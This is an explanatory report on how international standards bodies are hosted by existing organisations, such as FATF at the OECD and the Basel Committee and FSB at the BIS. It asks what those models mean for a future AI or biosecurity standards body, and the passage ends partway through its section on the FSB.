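# Institutional homes for international standards bodies in AI and biosecurity

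## What a host organisation gives a standards body

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. By its own count, 205 countries and territories have committed to apply them. FATF's staff work in Paris at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy states. FATF describes its secretariat as located at the OECD but independent of it.

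Many bodies that write international rules are hosted by an older organisation. Artificial intelligence and research on dangerous biological agents have again raised the question of who should host such a body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), for instance, listed FATF among the models for an AI standards organisation and left open whether a new body or an existing one should do the work.

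### Terms

A standard is a written rule or specification meant for common and repeated use. It usually binds nobody until a law or a contract adopts it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the main publishers of technical standards, count a document as a standard only if a recognised body has approved it by consensus. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, compares that definition with a broader one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which also includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The broader definition suits a comparison of institutions better, since finance ministries and food regulators write standards too.

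A voluntary standard can gain force in several ways. A parliament can cite it in a statute. In the European Union, a company that follows the European standards written to support the AI Act is presumed to comply with the Act. World Trade Organization rules encourage states to base their technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. Some standards spread without legal backing, as when railways share a gauge because trains could not otherwise cross from one network to the next. Most of the standards that people want for AI and biosecurity are safety standards, which are harder to get adopted. Roberts and Ziosi explain that these standards limit harm to outsiders, so companies typically adopt them only when regulators, customers or their own reputations give them a reason to.

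A standards body is a group that agrees on standards under a fixed procedure, whether or not it is legally an organisation. Its mandate is the decision that creates it and sets out what it may do, for how long and for whom. A mandate can be a treaty, but the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a short paragraph in the declaration of the 1989 summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, according to *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*. The secretariat is the permanent staff who draft texts, prepare meetings and keep the body running between meetings. A host organisation is an existing organisation that houses a standards body and supplies some of its staff, money, premises or legal standing.

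Legal personality is the capacity to sign contracts, employ people, hold money and be sued in one's own name. A body can get it from national law, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria did in 2002 when its founders set it up as a Swiss foundation. International law confers a stronger kind. *Back to Basics* (Daugirdas and Linos, 2023) uses the usual test: two or more states must make an agreement under international law that sets up at least one organ with a will of its own, such as a council that can outvote a member. An organisation that passes can conclude treaties and bring claims against states. It also typically has privileges and immunities, including untaxed salaries, protection from lawsuits, and premises and archives that national authorities may not enter or search.

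### What a host supplies

Two United Nations organisations publish the terms on which they host other bodies. The World Health Organization (WHO) hosts four health partnerships. UNOPS, the UN's office for project services, hosted one partnership in 2009 and fourteen in 2025, according to a UNOPS brochure (2025). These partnerships mainly coordinate or fund work on issues such as malaria and climate change rather than write standards, but a standards body would need much the same things from its host.

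The most basic thing a host provides is legal personality. Under WHO's manual, a hosted partnership has no legal personality of its own and relies on WHO's, so WHO signs its agreements and receives its donors' money. A committee without its own legal personality or a host's cannot sign a lease or accept a grant.

The host also provides staff. When WHO hosts a partnership, the people in its secretariat are WHO staff, whom WHO recruits by competition under its own rules. The partnership's board takes part in choosing the executive director. Without permanent staff, a committee has nobody to turn the decisions of one meeting into a draft for the next. The terms of employment also affect who applies. When Daugirdas and Linos interviewed a dozen negotiators and senior officials about how international bodies work, the UN pension fund came up quite often.

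WHO and UNOPS make payments, keep accounts and arrange audits for the bodies they host. A body without these services cannot run a payroll or satisfy a donor ministry that wants audited statements. Hosting does not always include funding. Some hosts pay part of a body's costs, but WHO keeps its partnerships' budgets outside its own programme budget, and UNOPS describes its hosted bodies as fully self-funded.

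Premises and meeting services are the easiest to replace. The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons, relies on Australia and France to host its annual plenary sessions, and the G20 passes the work to whichever member holds the chair. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) gives both as examples of how states manage without a headquarters. Without a fixed office, however, a body cannot easily keep its files and routines in one place as the chair rotates among members.

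Legitimacy is the hardest of these to measure. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who broadly agreed that the established standards organisations have a strong reputation with governments and industry because of their settled procedures. Many of those experts work inside such organisations, so the study also included outsiders and users of standards to offset this. Daugirdas and Linos argue that international institutions differ in status, with bodies affiliated to the UN near the top. The International Organization for Migration, their example, has met every legal test of an international organisation since 1989, but one senior official said outsiders long perceived it as "a super-big NGO". A new body without the standing of an established host may struggle to get even an observer's seat at the organisations whose members it hopes to persuade.

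The two hosts set different conditions. WHO insists on full membership of the partnership's governing body, and the partnership's work must complement WHO's without duplicating it. UNOPS takes a non-voting seat, asks that another UN agency with expertise in the subject join the board, and leaves strategy to that board. The UNOPS brochure's promise of "full strategic independence" deserves some caution, because the brochure is a sales document and hosted bodies must still follow UNOPS's rules and regulations.

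### Seven questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who gave the mandate? It may have been heads of government, ministers, a treaty conference or a private group, and whoever gave it can often narrow it or let it lapse.
2. What is the legal form? The body may have its own legal personality, share its host's, or have none.
3. Who employs the staff? The employer's rules govern hiring, pay and dismissal. Some staff are secondees, officials on loan from a member government or agency that usually goes on paying their salaries.
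4. Who pays? Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay by a formula. Voluntary contributions are money that members or others choose to give, often for a named purpose, and a donor can stop giving.
5. Who may join? A small group of like-minded states agrees faster, but states outside it have less reason to accept the result.
6. Why do states follow the standards? Trade law may push them, or fear of losing access to a market, or peer review, in which other members assess a state's laws and practice and sometimes publish ratings.
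7. How can the arrangement end? The mandate may have an expiry date, or either side may be able to give notice.

A host can employ a standards body's staff without deciding its direction or budget. In a WHO partnership, for example, the board makes those decisions and WHO employs the people who carry them out.

### Why governments build inside existing organisations

In their influential paper *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue that states set up formal organisations for two properties, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means a stable structure with an administrative staff, and independence means authority to act with some autonomy, and often neutrally, within a defined field. As Daugirdas and Linos summarise it, the reasoning builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 theory of the firm. When the same parties bargain repeatedly, a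 standing structure is more efficient than starting afresh each time. A permanent forum already has voting rules and formats, and information from a neutral staff is more credible than the same information from one government.

Getting those benefits from scratch is difficult. A new formal organisation usually needs a treaty, which governments must negotiate and then ratify at home. Officials told Daugirdas and Linos that the difficulty of getting treaties through the US Senate often ruled out American participation in new international bodies. A body inside an existing organisation can use a treaty that states have already ratified.

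States have also turned to informal bodies, which have no treaty behind them. Vabulas and Snidal define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of at least three states that meets repeatedly on the basis of shared expectations and has no secretariat of its own. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count more than 140 such bodies, up from 27 in 1990, while the number of formal organisations has grown only from 320 to 340. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) argues that states choose informality when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) adds that informal bodies let states make decisions together without handing authority to anyone.

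Informal bodies often ask a formal organisation or one of their members to organise their meetings. A standards body with a hosted secretariat but no treaty is one step more formal. Vabulas and Snidal recognise this in-between type but leave it out of their main dataset, which covers only bodies that began with neither a treaty nor a secretariat, so their figures describe a closely related type of body. Of the 149 informal bodies created since 1815, only 19 (13 per cent) had ended without replacement by 2017, compared with 34 per cent of formal organisations. The informal bodies are younger on average, which favours them in this comparison. Another 36 had become more formal, 21 of them by adding a permanent secretariat without a treaty. The remaining 94 stayed as they were.

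Daugirdas and Linos followed the networks of officials that Anne-Marie Slaughter had praised in *A New World Order* (2004) as nimble alternatives to international organisations, and found that most had since widened their membership, built up secretariats or sought immunities. They attribute this to informality saving money at the start but costing money later. The Global Fund, for example, avoided a treaty so that it could start quickly, but then had to secure privileges under the national laws of one state after another, arrange for an international tribunal to hear its employment disputes, and obtain observer status at the UN General Assembly. A formal organisation gets much of this as a matter of course.

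Part of the disagreement comes from the samples. Vabulas and Snidal exclude the lower-level technical networks on which Daugirdas and Linos concentrate. Those networks, which include FATF and the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, are closer to standards bodies. But Daugirdas and Linos also use a dozen interviews with negotiators and international officials, and such interviews tend to turn up people who value secure posts and official status. Daugirdas and Linos looked for written corroboration where they could.

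Existing organisations often help design new ones, sometimes without waiting for governments to approach them. In *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny*, Johnson recorded who helped design each of 180 randomly sampled intergovernmental organisations. States alone designed those created before 1945. Staff of existing organisations helped design about 40 per cent of those created between 1945 and 1949, and between 55 and 80 per cent in each decade since the 1950s. Among all the organisations that exist today, the share is 65 per cent. The staff's role varied widely. Six UN organisations largely created UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV and AIDS, with states approving the result, whereas OECD staff negotiated over the International Energy Agency at states' invitation.

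Statistical tests in *Looking beyond States* (Johnson 2013) suggest that such officials get to take part in design when states need expertise they lack and the subject is some way from "high politics", meaning matters of security or state survival. AI and biosecurity meet the first condition more clearly than the second. FATF is one of Johnson's exceptions, because a small group of rich and technically confident states designed it with essentially no help from international staff. Its secretariat is nevertheless housed at the OECD, so a high rate of help with designing new bodies is not evidence that existing organisations house them equally often.

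### What the host brings with it

Johnson argues more broadly that officials who help design a new body tend to shield it from governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gets part of its money from two UN bodies, the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, which makes it harder for the United States to discipline the panel by withholding its contribution. That protection would help a standards body that has to publish unwelcome findings about powerful members, but a government that wants to keep control of the body might prefer it not to have that protection.

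A host has its own members, politics and budget troubles, and these affect the body it houses. WHO's Executive Board, a group of governments that may care little about a new partnership, decides whether WHO will host it. WHO may then decline to carry out a decision of the partnership's own board if it judges that the decision conflicts with WHO's rules or policies or exposes WHO to liability. The partnership's publications go through WHO's clearance procedures. WHO's recruitment freezes can apply to the partnership's secretariat, even though the partnership raises its own money. The partnership must also hold a reserve for long-term staff costs and pay for most claims that its staff bring against WHO.

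Either side can end a WHO hosting arrangement with six months' written notice. WHO then consults the hosted partnership, but it alone decides which posts to abolish and how to settle with the staff. UNOPS promises at least 12 months' notice if it decides to withdraw. Neither period is long for a body that would have to find a new legal home and rehire its secretariat.

A host's rules on private companies may matter most for AI, where a few firms hold much of the technical knowledge. WHO admits private-sector representatives to a partnership's board only after due diligence and a check for conflicts of interest, and its general policy on outside organisations governs the secretariat's other dealings with the private sector. An AI standards body under similar rules would have to clear each developer before giving it a seat on the board.

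## The Financial Action Task Force at the OECD

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. Paragraph 53 of their 56-paragraph declaration, available online from The American Presidency Project, an archive of US presidential documents, lists measures against drugs. The last is to "convene a financial action task force" from the summit countries and any others interested in the problem. The leaders wanted it to assess what governments were already doing to keep drug money out of banks, to consider further steps, including changes to national law, and to report by April 1990. Most of the declaration concerned other matters, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*, mentioned the task force in passing and reported that 10 of the communiqué's 22 pages dealt with the environment.

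The Financial Action Task Force was founded on a political promise between governments, so it could start work at once, without ratification by any parliament. It had 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Australia, Spain and Switzerland. In April 1990 it published the Forty Recommendations, which ask governments, among other things, to make money laundering a crime and to have banks identify their customers.

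FATF had then done what the leaders asked of it, but in June 1991 finance ministers decided to continue it for at least three years so that members could check one another's progress and persuade other countries to adopt the rules. That work needed a permanent staff. According to FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992), the group set up a small secretariat inside the OECD in 1991. The OECD was a convenient host because FATF already held most of its meetings there, France had chaired the group for its first two years, and once Iceland and Singapore joined in 1991, its members included every OECD country and a few other financial centres.

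FATF's mandate stayed temporary for three decades. Citing FATF's announcement, *FATF Under Review* (Bahamas Financial Services Board, 2004) reported that the body still had no tightly defined constitution and would last only while its member governments agreed that it was necessary. That year the members renewed the mandate for a record eight years, saying that FATF's work now covered terrorist financing and that it needed stability (Bahamas Financial Services Board, *FATF Renews Mandate*, 2004). Another eight-year term followed in 2012. In April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended, on the ground that the threats FATF dealt with were not going to go away (FATF, 2019).

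FATF's mandate is open-ended, but it is still a weak legal basis. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) creates no legal rights or obligations. Ministers meet every two years, most recently in April 2026, and may revise it when they choose. It sets no notice period for ending the OECD's role, unlike the hosting terms that WHO and UNOPS publish.

### What the OECD supplies and what it does not control

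The OECD provides the secretariat and its offices, and FATF pays for them from its own budget. The staff has grown from three people to 50 in 2019 and 68 in mid-2024, eight of them on loan from member governments. FATF's 2024-25 annual report, as summarised by the Mexican accountants' institute IMCP (2026), lists 86 staff from 27 countries. The 2025 budget lines total about €15.4 million, including €11.4 million for salaries and related costs. The OECD charges a fixed fee of €956,300, about 6 per cent of the total, plus office rent. FATF would therefore still have most of its current expenses if it moved out of the OECD, and it would have to arrange its own payroll, contracts and legal cover.

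Each member country pays an equal base fee plus an amount that rises with the size of its economy, calculated by the OECD's method. Voluntary contributions for particular projects made up 34 per cent of the budget in 2023-24 (FATF, 2025). Ministers promised in April 2024 to increase core funding, partly because the secretariat needed more certainty in planning and hiring.

FATF's independence comes from its rules on who appoints and instructs its officials. FATF job notices, such as one carried by AML Intelligence, use the OECD's wording and describe the secretariat as provided by the OECD. But FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, appoints the executive secretary, approves the budget and adopts the standards. The staff answer to FATF's president, a senior official from a member country who serves for two years and, under the mandate, owes a duty to FATF alone. The OECD has only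 observer status, like Interpol and the World Bank. WHO, by contrast, insists on a full seat on the governing body of any partnership it hosts.

FATF also chooses its own members. Its membership closely matched the OECD's in 1991 but has since diverged. China, which has never belonged to the OECD, joined FATF in 2007, and a Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, held the presidency in 2019-20. Brazil, India, South Africa and Singapore also belong to FATF but not the OECD, while some OECD countries, such as Poland and Chile, take part in FATF only through regional bodies. China pays its FATF dues under an OECD formula without accepting the other obligations of OECD membership. A host's membership therefore need not limit that of the body it houses, provided that the body's own plenary decides who joins.

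Members can also discipline one another without the host. They suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension was still in force in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). The plenary decides by consensus, so a few reluctant members can block stronger measures.

### From a recommendation to a bank's decision

A FATF standard starts in a working group, where members, regional bodies and observers such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank may take part. FATF consults banks and other businesses on many drafts. The plenary, which meets three times a year, then adopts the text by consensus.

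Governments have to put FATF's standard into national law, since FATF cannot legislate. FATF members commit to implementing it fully, and the other countries that apply it make a similar commitment through nine regional bodies. Sometimes another institution makes the rules binding. For example, a European Community directive required member governments to pass laws against money laundering by 1 January 1993.

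FATF first asked members to report on themselves. In 1990-91 the form allowed only a yes or no for each recommendation, so members learned little about actual progress. In 1991 they designed a tougher form of peer review, which FATF calls mutual evaluation. At least three examiners from at least two countries studied a member's written answers, visited the country and interviewed officials. The secretariat drafted a report, the other members questioned it line by line in a joint meeting, and the plenary approved the final version. France was the first member evaluated, in January 1992. FATF at first kept the full reports confidential and published only summaries, but it now publishes the reports in full.

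The reviews have also become more demanding. They originally concentrated on whether a country had the right laws. Since 2013 assessors have also judged whether those laws work, for instance by looking at prosecutions, confiscated assets and the supervision of banks. Assessors rate a country on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 practical outcomes.

A country that does badly, or refuses to take part, can end up on one of two lists. The milder one, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is usually called the grey list. A country on it has agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The black list is for countries that have serious deficiencies and against which FATF calls for action. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to have their banks make extra checks on business with all three, and also to impose countermeasures against Iran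 and North Korea.

Côte d'Ivoire went through the grey-list procedure in two years. FATF listed it on 25 October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government strengthened bank supervision, gave investigators better access to company ownership records and brought more prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and sent a team to check. It removed the country on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco.

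Banks take the last step in applying FATF's lists. On the day of those removals, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, told American banks to consider the new lists when reviewing their risk policies, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing alone does not oblige an American bank to make extra checks on every customer linked to the country. But US law requires a bank that holds an account for a foreign bank to assess how well the foreign bank's home country controls money laundering, and a FATF list is the obvious source for that assessment. The European Union goes further by keeping its own list of high-risk countries, drawn largely from FATF's, which obliges banks to make extra checks.

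FATF puts pressure on countries indirectly, without issuing orders to banks. A country's banks need accounts with banks in New York, London or Frankfurt, and those banks would rather turn away some business than risk a fine. An AI standards body modeled on FATF would need a substitute for this dependence.

### Terrorist financing in 2001

FATF can write rules quickly. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its members held a special meeting in Washington and agreed on eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, under which governments should make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and have banks report suspicious transactions. In 2012 FATF merged them into its main set of 40 recommendations.

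The UN General Assembly had adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it by September 11, 2001, and it did not take effect until April 2002. FATF could act sooner because it already had a staff, experts who knew one another and a set of rules for banks that it could extend.

National parliaments acted more slowly than FATF. In 2015 FATF checked whether the laws of nearly 200 countries and territories properly criminalised terrorist financing and allowed the freezing of assets. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history written for its thirtieth anniversary, 96 countries then passed new legislation to fix deficiencies. About half the world's governments therefore still had gaps in their laws 14 years after FATF wrote the rules. The urgency of 2001 also helped FATF act quickly.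 The UN Security Council had imposed binding duties on all states on 28 September, before FATF acted, so FATF was adding detail to obligations that governments had already accepted.

### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They compared capital inflows in countries on and off the list, using data from 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Because many other things drive investment, they used a machine-learning method to choose which country characteristics to control for. They found that grey-listing reduced inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

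That very large number deserves some caution. Countries are listed because their institutions are weak, which also deters investors, and the method can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. A few small financial centres with enormous inflows relative to GDP could also pull up the average.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, measured payments more directly, using records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers. After a country was listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not change. This supports the view that listing does harm, but the study gives no sum to compare with the IMF figure.

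In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by FATF were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing than similar unlisted countries. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international markets, as one would expect if the pressure comes from banks and investors.

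Much less is known about whether leaving the list reverses the damage. Banks continue to make their own checks afterwards, and allAfrica's report on Côte d'Ivoire warns that removal does not guarantee cheaper borrowing or new investment.

### The case for poorer states, and FATF's reply

Critics say that poorer states bear most of the burden. These countries have few trained investigators and bank supervisors, so they score badly in reviews. Foreign banks may then decide that a small market is not worth the trouble and close accounts there altogether. This makes it harder for migrants to send money home and for charities to pay their staff. FATF acknowledges in its own history that "over-compliance remains frequent" among countries applying its rules. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had found low effectiveness in 84 per cent of the outcomes they rated in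 the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

Critics also object to who makes the decisions. Of FATF's 40 members, South Africa is the only African state. The regional bodies attend as associate members and their views inform the plenary's consensus, but most countries that FATF can list have no vote of their own on the standards or the lists.

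FATF has responded mainly by changing which countries it reviews. In October 2024 it decided to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It now reviews the least developed countries only where it sees a significant risk, and gives them two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing. In October 2026 the plenary added tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported. The standards stay the same for everyone. FATF can also point out that it does not list only poor countries. Monaco was on the grey list until October 2026, and Türkiye and South Africa, both FATF members, have been on it.

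These changes address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about power. None of the G7 countries that founded FATF has ever been on a FATF list, although in 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. FATF adopted a new review of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

### Two other bodies at the OECD

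The OECD also hosts the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members, unlike FATF's, have legally binding obligations. Western governments created the agency in November 1974, after the oil shock of the previous winter. The OECD's council set it up as an autonomous agency within the organisation, and the founding states also signed a treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program. Members must hold emergency oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and share oil in a serious shortage. Like FATF, the IEA has its own governing body, and its staff are on the OECD's payroll.

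Under the IEA's treaty, only OECD members can join. That made sense in 1974, when nearly all the large oil importers were in the OECD. China, now the world's largest oil importer, cannot join. Since 2015 it has been an "association" country, which lets it take part in some of the IEA's work without a vote or a duty to hold oil stocks. India asked for full membership in 2023, but the same rule applies to it. FATF's mandate, unlike the IEA's treaty, does not tie membership to membership in its host organization.

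The OECD has opened its tax work to non-members, but this has not settled every dispute. Between 2013 and 2015, the OECD and the G20 wrote a package of rules to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. In 2016 they opened the work to other countries by creating the Inclusive Framework, which now has more than 140 members. Members formally take part on an equal footing, and the OECD's tax department serves as the secretariat. In October 2021, 136 of the then 140 members agreed on a plan that included a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join the agreement.

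Many developing countries objected that they had joined only after richer states had set the agenda, and that the staff worked for the OECD, whose members were mostly the home countries of the multinationals. They often had too few officials to follow the many technical meetings. African governments took the matter to the United Nations, where every state has a vote. In November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted by 125 to 48, with nine abstentions, to begin work on a UN tax convention. The United States, Japan and every member of the European Union voted against. In December 2024 the full Assembly approved the terms for the negotiations by 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, and set 2027 as the target for a finished text.

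Opponents argued that the UN would duplicate the OECD's work and that rules passed by majority vote would fail if the countries with the largest companies ignored them. The United States walked out of the UN talks in February 2025. The Inclusive Framework continues alongside the talks, and in January 2026 it agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main parts of the minimum tax. That kept the United States from retaliating against the tax, but it gave critics another example of rules being relaxed for a powerful OECD member.

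FATF has many of the same weaknesses. A small group wrote its rules before most countries had any say, and its staff work in the same organisation. Yet there has been no comparable move to the UN. One reason is that tax rules divide revenue between states, so one treasury's gain is often another's loss, whereas few governments openly defend money laundering. Another is that the UN Security Council has backed FATF's work, for example in resolution 2462 of March 2019, which recognised FATF's essential role in setting global standards. A government that took its complaints about FATF to the UN would therefore be appealing to an organisation that has already endorsed it.

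## The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board at the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the main international rules for banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rule-making more widely. The BIS pays for both out of its own profits, so their members are not billed for staff costs as FATF's member governments are.

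### A bank for central banks

Governments set up the BIS in 1930, at first to handle Germany's First World War reparations. Its members are now 63 central banks and monetary authorities, including the US Federal Reserve, the People's Bank of China and the European Central Bank. The BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019) include its founding charter, a 1936 protocol on its immunities and a 1987 agreement with Switzerland on its legal status there. Bodies hosted by the BIS share these legal protections.

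The BIS is also a working bank. Central banks need somewhere safe to keep part of their foreign currency reserves, and about 200 central banks and other official institutions use its services. It takes their deposits, invests the money and keeps the difference between what it earns and the interest it pays them. Converted into dollars, the accounts in the BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) show that it earned about $1.2 billion on average deposits of nearly $500 billion, a margin of roughly a quarter of one per cent. It earned another $800 million by investing its own capital. After running costs of about $630 million, it made a profit of $1.4 billion. It proposed to pay some $300 million of that to its shareholders as dividends and add the rest to its reserves.

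Hosting costs very little by comparison. In the same year the BIS gave 17.7 million Swiss francs (about $22 million) to three legally separate bodies: the FSB, an association of insurance supervisors and an association of deposit insurers. The BIS was also the legal employer of 85 people in their secretariats. The Basel Committee has no separate legal identity, so its costs are part of the bank's ordinary budget.

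The BIS's board of 18 senior central bankers approves that budget each year. Governments pay no dues, so a government that dislikes a new banking rule cannot withhold them in protest. The central banks give up money that could have gone into dividends or reserves, but the sums are small and the committees do work that central banks want done.

The BIS's *Committees* page describes the groups it houses as having their own governance and reporting lines, but many of the same people run the BIS and these groups. In April 2026 the BIS's board included Erik Thedéen, who chaired the Basel Committee, and Andrew Bailey, who chaired the FSB. Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's general manager, had chaired the Basel Committee until 2024. This overlap makes disputes between the BIS and the groups it houses unlikely, but it also gives outsiders who distrust one little reason to trust the other.

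### The Basel Committee

In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades, after the German markets had shut but while New York was still open. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day and never received the dollars they were due in return. Franklin National Bank in New York failed a few months later. According to the BIS, the two collapses exposed how poorly supervisors were watching banks' international business. At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, created the Basel Committee, which first met in February 1975.

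The Basel Committee first addressed who should supervise a bank's branches abroad. A 1975 agreement, the Concordat, divided this responsibility between home-country and host-country authorities. In the 1980s, when Latin American governments could not repay their debts, the committee turned to capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors who demanded more capital from their own banks put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so each supervisor had a reason to wait for others to act first.

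The first Basel accord, published in July 1988, dealt with this by setting a common minimum capital requirement. A bank multiplies each loan by a weight that reflects its risk, for example 100 per cent for a loan to a company and 50 per cent for a home mortgage, and needs capital worth at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. A company loan of $100 requires $8 of capital, and a mortgage of the same size requires $4. Member countries had until the end of 1992 to comply. The Basel Committee records that virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually introduced the rule, including many that had no seat on the committee.

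The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives its decisions no legal force. The committee's members, central banks and bank supervisors, promise to put the standards into their own rules by an agreed date and to let other members review how they did it. The committee decides by consensus and meets about three times a year. It asks that representatives be senior officials with the authority to commit their institutions.

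The committee reports to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which consists of the heads of its member authorities. That group approves the charter, sets the general direction of the committee's work and appoints its chair for a three-year term, renewable once. Finance ministers are not part of this chain. The BIS provides the secretariat, but most of the professional staff are seconded from member authorities. The committee's chair appoints the secretary general, typically for three years, after hearing from a selection panel that includes one senior BIS representative. Secondees bring recent experience of supervising banks and return home understanding why rules are worded as they are, but the frequent turnover means the secretariat must keep training new staff.

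The committee usually opens a draft standard for public comment for 90 days and publishes the responses. Banks comment heavily because the rules directly affect their profits, which gives them more reason than anyone else to read several hundred pages of technical text.

### Basel III from agreement to national law

The financial crisis of 2007-09 showed that many banks had too little capital and too little cash. The governors and heads of supervision announced higher minimum capital requirements in September 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November, and the committee published the text, known as Basel III, in December. The negotiation took roughly two years from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, compared with almost six years for the second accord, Basel II.

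Basel III concentrated on common equity, the most reliable form of capital. Under the old rules, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needed only about €2 billion of common equity. Basel III raised the minimum to €4.5 billion and added a buffer of €2.5 billion. A bank may use the buffer, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses while it does. Basel III also capped total borrowing regardless of risk and required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

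In 2017 the committee finished the reforms by limiting banks' use of their own risk models. Large banks may calculate their own risk weights, and the committee had found that their results varied to a worrying degree. The 2017 text sets a floor, so if the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own model may not bring the figure below €72.5 billion.

Since 2012 the committee has monitored adoption by publishing regular progress reports on which members have issued which rules, and by sending teams from other members to compare a country's rules with the Basel text. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed the capital rules of every member jurisdiction. Many governments corrected their rules during the reviews, which is probably the programme's largest effect.

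The reviews of the two biggest banking markets, published in December 2014, had less effect. The reviewers graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The European grade was low partly because the EU had exempted banks' derivative contracts with non-financial companies from a charge meant to cover losses when a trading partner's credit weakens. The EU has kept that exemption. The Basel Committee has no equivalent of FATF's lists, so it can take no further step after publishing a grade.

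Countries can also comply with the Basel standards and still leave large gaps, because the standards are meant for internationally active banks. In 2019 American regulators exempted most mid-sized banks from the 30-day liquidity requirement. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, was among them. It failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

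The 2017 rules have fared worse than those of 2010. Members were to apply them from January 2022, a date later postponed to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of them in January 2025 but that year postponed the part on banks' trading for a second time, to January 2027. Britain moved its own start to January 2027. In the United States, regulators proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised capital requirements at the largest banks by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned against them, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision proposed an increase of about 9 per cent instead, but regulators never adopted it. Their successors under the Trump administration began writing another version, and at the end of 2025 the United States had no final rule.

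Four American institutions sit on the Basel Committee, more than from any other country, and all of them had joined the 2017 consensus. After they delayed, the European Commission and the Bank of England postponed too, both citing uncertainty about American plans as a reason. Neither wanted its banks to compete in New York under stricter rules than their rivals. The committee exists to stop supervisors from waiting for one another, and it is much less effective when the supervisors of the largest market delay.

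The Basel Committee still calls full and consistent implementation its highest priority, according to the BIS. In March, the FSB (2026) acknowledged a wider slowdown in carrying out reforms agreed by the G20 and said the next phase of a review would look for the causes.

### The Financial Stability Board

The G20 leaders created the FSB in London in April 2009. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that the G7 had set up ten years earlier. Separate bodies already wrote standards for banks, insurers, securities markets and accounting, but no one had clear responsibility for risks that spanned these areas. The FSB brings those bodies together with finance ministries, central banks and market regulators. It has 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies. The BIS is a member, so it takes full part in the board's decisions, whereas the OECD is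 only an observer at FATF.

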